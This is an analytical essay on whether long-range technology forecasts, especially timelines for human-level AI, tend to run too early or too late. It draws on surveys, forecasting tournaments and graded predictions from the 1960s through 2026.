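The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that forecasters favour dates twenty years away because these are near enough to matter but far enough off that a wrong prediction is unlikely to harm their careers.

If forecasters chose dates to outlast their own careers, young forecasters would name more distant dates than old ones. AI Impacts tested the Maes-Garreau law and found practically no such correlation, which counts against the strict version of this explanation. The result does not count against a looser version, in which everyone assumes the public will have forgotten the forecast after twenty years, because that assumption would not make dates vary with age.

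The looser version implies that people with a professional stake in AI should make forecasts fifteen to twenty-five years ahead more often than outsiders do. Armstrong's recount by group, in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, partly fits this.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
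| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

But ordinary AI researchers also have careers to protect, and they chose dates fifteen to twenty-five years ahead only half as often as AGI researchers did. The same pattern would appear if optimists were more likely to join AGI research and everyone forecast honestly. The data include only a handful of futurists and outsiders, so a couple of forecasts could change the results.

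The famous failed forecasts also do not seem to have come from researchers trying to avoid being held to them. Simon was forty-one when he predicted that computers would win at chess within ten years, and he was still answering questions about it four decades later. The failure does not seem to have hurt his career, since he won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, eleven years after the deadline passed. If a failed forecast does so little harm, researchers have little reason to choose dates so distant that they will not have to answer for them.

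In his study of timelines, Muehlhauser suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on self-interest for why people so often name dates between ten and fifty years away. When nobody can see a clear path to a technology, a date less than ten years away seems too soon, and one more than fifty years away seems overconfident unless the forecaster has a specific obstacle in mind. He proposes checking whether forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight and quantum computers, also tend to fall in this range. If they do, career incentives in AI are unlikely to be the reason.

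There is better evidence that the need for funding encouraged exaggeration. In the 1982 *Fortune* article, Patrick Winston recalled that when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Buehler and colleagues similarly mention that promoters of public works may deliberately understate a project's time and cost to get it approved. These are reasons to distrust a date in a funding proposal, but they apply less to an anonymous survey, where respondents gain nothing from sounding hopeful.

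Removing the incentive to impress people might not remove the bias. In the second of the student studies, Buehler and colleagues told some participants that the study's purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions, and told the others only that it was about students' activities. The two groups were equally optimistic. The students had no funding at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence about researchers who do, but it shows that people can predict dates that are too early even when they aren't trying to please anyone.

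Incentives can also push dates later, as may have happened in the 1970s, when researchers grew wary of bold claims. Leaders of AI companies have recently made forecasts of one to four years. Most of them will still be in their jobs when those dates arrive, so a wish to avoid answering for a wrong forecast cannot explain their choice of dates. The need to raise money might explain it, but so might sincere belief based on what they see inside their companies, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

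## How long-range forecasts of other technologies turned out

If AI researchers predict dates that are too early because they need funding or mistake a first step for steady progress, people who forecast other technologies should make the same errors. Their forecasts can also be checked against more outcomes. A list of a hundred inventions has a hundred outcomes, though some depend on one another. The AI record is weaker in this respect because every forecast of human-level AI shares one outcome. Researchers have scored several lists of inventions, but most counted only hits and misses, not whether the misses were too early or too late.

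### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) found that about 45% of these forecasts were accurate. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" through "Okay" and "Not Yet" to "Oops" and "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

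About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The judges gave some of their best ratings to direct satellite broadcasts and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 while its costs fell. This gives only some reason to trust AI forecasts, because Moravec's forecast of computer power also followed a steady trend and came true early, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

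The 55% of forecasts that failed do not by themselves show a bias, because a forecast that put an innovation too late could not count as a failure. Kahn and Wiener predicted that each innovation would exist by 2000, so one that appeared as early as 1975 counted as a success. A forecast could fail only if the innovation had not arrived, so every miss was either too early or about something that will never happen.

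Whether the list was too optimistic therefore depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Someone who gave every item a 45% chance would have been about right. Kahn and Wiener put their agreement with the list at 90% to 95%, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive in time. He supports this reading with their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred were even more likely.

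On this reading, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They also expected things too soon, since they put too high a probability on them happening by 2000. The reading is open to some doubt because they also wrote that the book did not try to predict "any particular aspect of the future".

### Military technology in 2020

Military forecasts have the highest score at this range. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, information technology scored higher: forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and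 vehicles.

Kott and Perconti set a fairly easy standard for success. They counted a forecast as fulfilled if any advanced country had a tested prototype of the technology, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. They chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment in quantity. It resembles the AI Impacts instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and forecasts of widespread use would have been harder to fulfil. They also discarded statements too vague to judge. But they removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which made some forecasts harder to fulfil.

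This study did not record the direction of the errors either. Most of the statements could be wrong only by predicting a technology too early, but a few could be wrong by being too pessimistic. One forecaster said that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy other aircraft. The average of 0.76 combines both kinds of statement.

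### Three science-fiction writers and Ray Kurzweil

Kahn was a professional forecaster. Holden Karnofsky wanted to see how well thoughtful people do without special training, so he asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Arb searched 475 files covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and left out their fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, and its percentages exclude ambiguous ones.

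| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Share right, technology only | Share right, difficult predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

Karnofsky thinks Asimov's forecasting record is impressive, Heinlein's is bad and Clarke's is somewhere in between. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that people in 2014 would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for a good score and is judging by how surprising the correct predictions seem.

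He wanted to answer critics who say that nobody can predict anything useful about the distant future. A success rate near one half on non-obvious predictions is a reasonable answer, but it is weak evidence about bias, because Arb recorded only whether each prediction had come true. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so nobody could calculate their error in years, and Arb gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Some of the dated misses were plainly too early, such as Clarke's 1949 prediction of robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983.

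Karnofsky also reports two checks of predictions that Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were split about evenly between true or weakly true and false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, 52% were flatly false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered the others by almost three to one. Karnofsky describes Kurzweil as "too aggressive overall", meaning that he expected developments too early. The 2019 predictions were made twenty years ahead, which makes them closely comparable to the AI forecasts, but they come from only one, unusually bold forecaster.

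### Studies that measured the error in years

Two related studies did record the direction of forecasting errors. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Its success rates, as quoted by Kott and Perconti, were 38% to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

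The gap between 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% is partly a matter of scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1995 about 2020, the horizon is 25 years, so the window runs from mid-2012 to mid-2027. The two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same forecast:

| Event happens | "By 2020" rule | 30% window |
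| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | Right | Wrong, forecast too late |
| 2015 | Right | Right |
| 2025 | Wrong | Right |
| 2035 | Wrong | Wrong, forecast too early |

Open Philanthropy then paid for a larger study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which extracted forecasts of ten years or more from sixteen documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment. Using the same 30% window, Mullins judged 152 of 435 forecasts (35%) successful. The success rate for technology alone was 37%, so technology was not unusually hard to forecast.

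Success hardly varied with horizon, at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for eleven to twenty years and 36% beyond twenty. But the window in which a forecast counts as successful grows with the horizon, from about seven years for a ten-year forecast to about nineteen for a thirty-year one. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. If that is a fair comparison, the forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guesses would at ten years, and only slightly more often at thirty. Muehlhauser does not find this model of guessing convincing, but even without it, the widening window makes success rates hard to compare across horizons.

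The forecasting method mattered more. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert opinion. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and numerical methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's data, experts were worse at both. Excluding outliers, the predicted event had happened for 19 of 58 expert forecasts, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on numerical trends. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the result may reflect that study more than experts in general.

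Like Fye and colleagues, Mullins concluded that forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. Combining Mullins's averages for each method gives a mean error of about −1 year, meaning the predicted dates were very slightly too late on average. This is the best evidence against a general optimism bias in long-range forecasting, but it has two flaws that make the forecasts look later than they were.

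First, a forecast's error in years can be measured only once the event has happened. Mullins could calculate this error for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. If any of the other 187 predicted an event that was still to come, that forecast was too early by an unknown amount. The 1964 expert forecasts show how much these missing errors can matter. The 19 events that happened came an average of six years sooner than forecast, but two thirds of the forecasts had not come true.

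Second, Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so Mullins scored the forecast as thirteen years too late, although it may have meant only that the stations would still have them. The RAND experts expected soldiers to be using a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the analysts pointed out that the bazooka dated from 1942. Mullins excluded the most extreme cases from the statistics but kept milder ones like the antennas.

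### Cultured meat

Optimism bias is much clearer in forecasts about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising and killing an animal. By 2021, people had made at least 273 public predictions about its progress, and 84 had come due. Nine of those had come true and 75 had failed, a failure rate of 89%. The vast majority of the failed predictions were too early, because companies developed and sold the product more slowly than people had hoped.

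Cultured meat had seemed only a few years away since about 2010. AI has similarly been called twenty years away again and again, but the cultured meat forecasts looked much less far ahead, so they are weak evidence about horizons of fifteen to twenty-five years. Many came from companies that needed investors, or from journalists repeating those companies' claims. Because the forecasts all concern one technology, a single unexpected difficulty, such as the cost of growing cells in bulk, could make dozens of them fail together. The 89% failure rate also excludes the 189 predictions that were still open. Failures made up 27% of the whole collection, and some of the open predictions may yet prove to have set dates that were too late.

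### Why so few forecasts can be scored

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser argues that past forecasts can teach us very little, mainly because forecasters seldom said precisely what they expected. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 has no stated standard for reliability. Another 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would qualify if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. Depending on the answer, Deep Blue's 1997 chess win could make the forecast a success or be irrelevant to it.

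Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but Mullins's two sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Mullins could check 57% of the forecasts that seemed clear enough to assess. In an earlier study, from 2012, Mullins could check about half (1,055 of 2,092), according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

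A forecast scored as correct may still not show much skill. Muehlhauser notes that most forecasters gave no probabilities, and that scorers rarely have a simple baseline, such as a poll from the time, for judging how hard the forecasts were. The people who produced or funded even the most prominent studies he found had apparently never checked them for accuracy, so the forecasters also had little reason to be careful. He commissioned Mullins's study but warns against drawing major conclusions from it.

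Kott and Perconti are more hopeful. They found it fairly easy to judge whether a technology had reached a given level of readiness, but they had already excluded vague statements. People may state a forecast more precisely when they have a trend to extend. If so, the forecasts left after this kind of screening are better than average.

### Amara's saying

People often explain missed forecasts by saying that we overestimate change in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. *The Perils of Prediction* attributes this saying to Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future. It explains the short-term overestimates by the press attention that a new technology attracts when it begins to catch on.

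The second half could follow if people expect steady progress but actual progress accelerates. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology to gain ten points a year on some scale, but its actual level after *t* years is *t*²/2. The forecast is too high until year 20, when both reach 200 points, and too low after that. The forecaster will therefore name too early a date for a milestone at 50 points (year 5 instead of year 10) and too late a date for one at 450 points (year 45 instead of year 30).

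The saying does not specify where the short term ends. A forecast fifteen to twenty-five years ahead could count as short-term or long-term, so anyone can use the saying to argue that such a forecast is too early or too late.

Most forecasts about cultured meat were for the near future and ran early, which fits the claim that short-range forecasts tend to be too optimistic. The evidence here is mostly against the claim that longer-range forecasts are less prone to run early. By that claim, Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 should have run early less often than those for 2009, but they failed far more often. Kahn and Wiener looked thirty-three years ahead and apparently expected about twice as many innovations as arrived. Mullins found no relationship between the horizon and the direction of the error, though that study included no horizons under ten years.

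These studies start from what people predicted, so they would miss much of the evidence for the second half. People who underestimate long-term change often fail to mention a technology at all, and none of these scores count omissions. Kott and Perconti consider this the most serious limitation of their work. A fairer test would start with a list of the important technologies of 2000 and count how many of them forecasters in the 1960s had foreseen.

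## Forecasts of AI tested in the 2020s

Three well-known forecasts of general machine ability, made between 1993 and 2011, named dates between 2023 and 2030, so they can now be compared with the failed forecasts of the 1960s. The earliest date was Vernor Vinge's, who predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. By the end of 2026 AI had outdone mathematicians on some famous problems, but few people would say it had surpassed human intelligence in general. On that view the forecast's stretch factor is at least 33 / 30 = 1.1. Vinge also gave a wider range, which ends in 2030 and has not yet passed.

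Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Turing described a five-minute conversation, but Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor requires three judges to each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Language models have passed tests that lasted minutes, which is encouraging for Kurzweil but does not decide the bet.

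In a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. A straight line between the first two dates gives about a 42% chance of arrival by 2026, and so a 58% chance that it would not have arrived by then. Legg's forecast therefore gets about −0.5 on the logarithmic score for open forecasts, compared with −7.3 for I. J. Good's 1970 forecast.

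So far, these three forecasts have been slightly early at worst. But people probably still quote them because they look plausible, and forecasts from the same years that gave 2010 as the date get less attention.

### Researchers' dates for HLMI

Surveys don't depend on which forecasters people remember. AI Impacts has published four rounds of its survey. It ran the latest in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The table gives the median predicted year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for the full automation of every occupation.

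| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | All occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI dates are from Portfolio. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the 2022 median one year later, at 2060.

From 2016 to 2022 the median date in the AI Impacts surveys moved only slightly earlier, so the expected wait shrank by more than a year for each year that passed. A separate survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022), fits this pattern, with a median of 2060 for machines that could do "every or almost every task" people can. Between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the AI Impacts median moved seventeen years earlier. AI Impacts kept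 its questions almost identical from round to round, so new wording does not explain the change.

It is less clear that respondents had worked out why they expected HLMI sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, one would expect people who move their HLMI forecast thirteen years earlier to change their minds about more of the steps on the way.

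None of the median forecast dates for HLMI has arrived yet. The 2016 respondents gave only a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, so its absence by then does not count against their forecast.

### What the date for all occupations shows about wording

In the December 2024 survey, the median date for automating every occupation was 56 years later than the date for HLMI. The gap has been at least that large in every round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests some possible reasons. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the HLMI question. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about one job that is hard to automate could easily lead them to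 give a later date for all occupations.

In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. AI has since advanced fastest in computing and mathematics.

Scott Alexander, who examined Platt's law, suggests more simply in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. A researcher who works on computer vision or robot arms may have no model of when human-level AI will arrive, and small changes in wording have large effects on people without a settled view.

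The wording of the question affects any attempt to measure bias. If machines become able to do every task and every job in 2065, the December 2024 respondents will have been 23 years too early on one question and 33 years too late on the other. That 56-year gap is larger than a bias of twenty years, so people could honestly disagree about the direction of such a bias even after the event.

Respondents in 2023 also estimated how far their own area had progressed toward human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years to reach human level, much closer to the 24 years they gave for HLMI than to the 93 years they gave for automating all occupations. This lends some support to the earlier date, though human-level performance in one research area is easier to reach than in everything.

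### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also covered narrower achievements. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 round, which went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The 21% who replied gave dates for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened by 2023. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and saw no consistent bias. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the respondents' 90% range.

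The table shows some of these forecasts alongside the ones a new group of researchers made in 2022.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved, as judged in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win at top-level poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
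| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | No |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | No |

The 2016 group may have been more optimistic than the tie at six each suggests. Fifteen of the 32 medians from 2016 fell on exactly 2026, a round ten years ahead. When Alexander scored them in 2023, any of these fifteen forecasts counted as too late if AI had already reached the milestone, but none could yet count as too early.

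The 2022 forecasts look far worse. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates. None could have been scored as late, because the earliest median was 2024 and Alexander was scoring in 2023. The better evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Some had already happened when AI Impacts asked. For example, a program had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents put that milestone in 2027. They may have assumed that AI Impacts would not ask about milestones already reached.

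That excuse doesn't apply to the five milestones that ChatGPT reached a few months after the survey closed, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Since one system achieved all five, they are closer to one large surprise than to five independent ones.

Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that felt right for a task of middling difficulty, and would have chosen the same number whenever they were asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates would have moved six years later if forecasters had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. The median change was three years, halfway between the two. The habit did no harm in 2016, when "about six years" happened to be right for several tasks, but by 2022 that answer was badly wrong.

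The physical tasks turned out differently from the software ones. All three in the table were still out of reach in 2023, but only laundry, forecast for 2016, was a clear miss, because the LEGO and running dates had not yet passed. The forecast for Angry Birds, which doesn't involve a robot, also seems to have been too early. However, AI Impacts defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to". Nobody may have tried very hard at Angry Birds, so the forecast could be correct without the scorer being able to tell.

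### The forecast about great mathematical problems

In 2023 AI Impacts added a milestone that soon produced the largest late error in the record: AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, solving one without further human help. The Clay Mathematics Institute set the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, offering a million dollars for each. The median answer in 2023 was 27 years, or 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. By December 2024 it was about 2054, according to Todd, so researchers had moved this date later while moving HLMI earlier.

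AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed on 20 November with a computer-checked proof, as Hindustan Times reported. The December 2024 forecast had a horizon of about 29 years and the actual wait was under two, which gives an error of −28 years and a stretch factor of about 0.06. An equal ratio of error in the other direction would mean a wait of nearly five centuries. A strict judge might ask how much people guided the models, but the score would barely change if a fully independent solution took a few more years.

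Forecasters with better records also failed to foresee the 2026 success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose AGI date of 2050 came up earlier, consists of more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A success in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but most of the experts evidently did not expect one within a year or so. Todd, who thought human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, gave a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw it, in July 2025, though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast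 "pure fantasy".

The researchers surveyed in 2016 were even less accurate about ordinary research mathematics. Their median forecast was 2066 for AI that routinely proves theorems fit for a top journal, and 2051 for AI that matches the best entrants in the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The theorem milestone requires the AI to choose the theorems as well as prove them, so solving problems posed by others may not satisfy it. By late 2026, though, AI was solving problems far harder than any in the Putnam.

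### The tournament of 2022

Tournaments have an advantage over surveys because participants give probabilities for precisely defined outcomes and have some reason to try hard. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI and climate, answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had clear answers by mid-2025.

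Four of these were about what AI could do. Three concerned scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long passages (QuALITY), and the fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

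| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. Four questions about one fast-moving technology are a small sample, because whatever raised one score probably raised the others.

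The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Specialists were the more optimistic group in both cases. The late AI forecasts therefore did not come from people who are pessimistic about technology in general, and these errors do not show a fixed temperamental bias among forecasters.

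Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants did no better than the simple rules of assuming nothing changes or extending the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The more accurate participants also showed no sign of holding different views about long-term risks from the less accurate ones. Accuracy over three years may therefore be a poor guide to whose date for human-level AI to believe.

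### The Metaculus tournament

Results from an older tournament were more mixed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts and weights them by past accuracy. The tournament offered prize money, and its questions had horizons of six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

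His test for bias works like this. Each forecast is a spread of possible values, so one can work out what share of the spread lay below the value that actually occurred. If forecasters are unbiased, these shares should be scattered evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions. If they underestimate progress, the actual values will bunch near the top. Prieto found no evidence of bias when he pooled all the questions. Separating them by type gave a different result:

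- Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks.
- They overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though this could easily be chance.

Prieto doubts that some questions in the second group had much to do with AI progress. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another counted new papers over six months, a number that may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. A 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI had found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Predicting progress too late seems to have become the usual error only after that.

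### Forecasts made for 2025 and 2026

Respondents to AI Digest's survey at the start of 2025 were unusually optimistic about AI progress, and they predicted benchmark results well. The figures below are from Epoch AI.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
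| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters who had a clear trend to extend were close on average. The worst error was in the revenue forecast, made by a group that expected more from AI than almost anyone else. This was partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old, but Epoch AI estimates that an up-to-date figure would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

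The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast slower progress. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, in hours of skilled human work. In April and May 2026, the panel's experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by 2030. AI scored 53% by the end of 2025.

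The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, also needs correcting because it is conditional. The experts gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 was their median date if that happened. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the date by which they gave AGI even odds is closer to 2058, which is roughly when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). This is approximate because it combines two medians. If the panel has underestimated progress toward AGI as much as it underestimated progress on benchmarks, 2058 is far too late, but its benchmark errors aren't enough to establish that.

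In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several of these groups, along with his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. In August 2025, Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, which were bolder forecasts than most of the panel's. AI scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

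Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early the next year he could not tell whether that would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores, expecting small early gains to be followed by small later ones. When a benchmark score rises by a constant ratio, going from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks much smaller. This second mistake would make almost anyone's forecast of progress on a new, hard benchmark too late.

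The comparison covers only eighteen months. Todd had also argued publicly that AGI was possible by 2030 and had an interest in showing that critics of such forecasts were wrong, although he graded his own predictions as too slow.

### Forecasts that ran early

Leaders of AI companies made most of the forecasts that were too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. He calls this only a little too optimistic, and the delay is small in months, but the stretch factor is 1 to 3. The top of that range is not far below the minimum of 3.3 for Simon's 1960 forecast. If the ratio held for longer horizons, something a leader expected in four years could take twelve.

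AI Forecast Ledger, a small website with no named author, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and marked four as missed. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025; Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90% of code; OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025; and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that AI would replace radiologists by 2021. The one correct prediction was that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. The site seeks out the most prominent predictions, so one success in five is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts in general.

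Some of these misses were also narrow. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's forecast was therefore nearly right for his own company, though wrong for the world as a whole. Insiders may often make this mistake, because they see what the best-equipped users can do and expect everyone else to catch up quickly. At Davos that winter, Amodei forecast that AI would be able to handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months.

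The most carefully graded early forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that five researchers at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It described AI taking over AI research during 2027 and soon becoming superhuman, and included dozens of checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario. They found that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the forecast pace, and raised that figure to about 75% with data up to July 2026. These paces correspond to stretch factors of about 1.5 (1 / 0.65) and 1.3 (1 / 0.75).

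Results varied considerably between measures. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but actual scores reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast, while its revenue of $20 billion was slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories of prediction; averaging all the individual predictions directly would have given 75% for 2025 alone.

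*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. They expected a typical outcome to be slower, so they should have expected progress at somewhat less than 100% of the scenario's pace.

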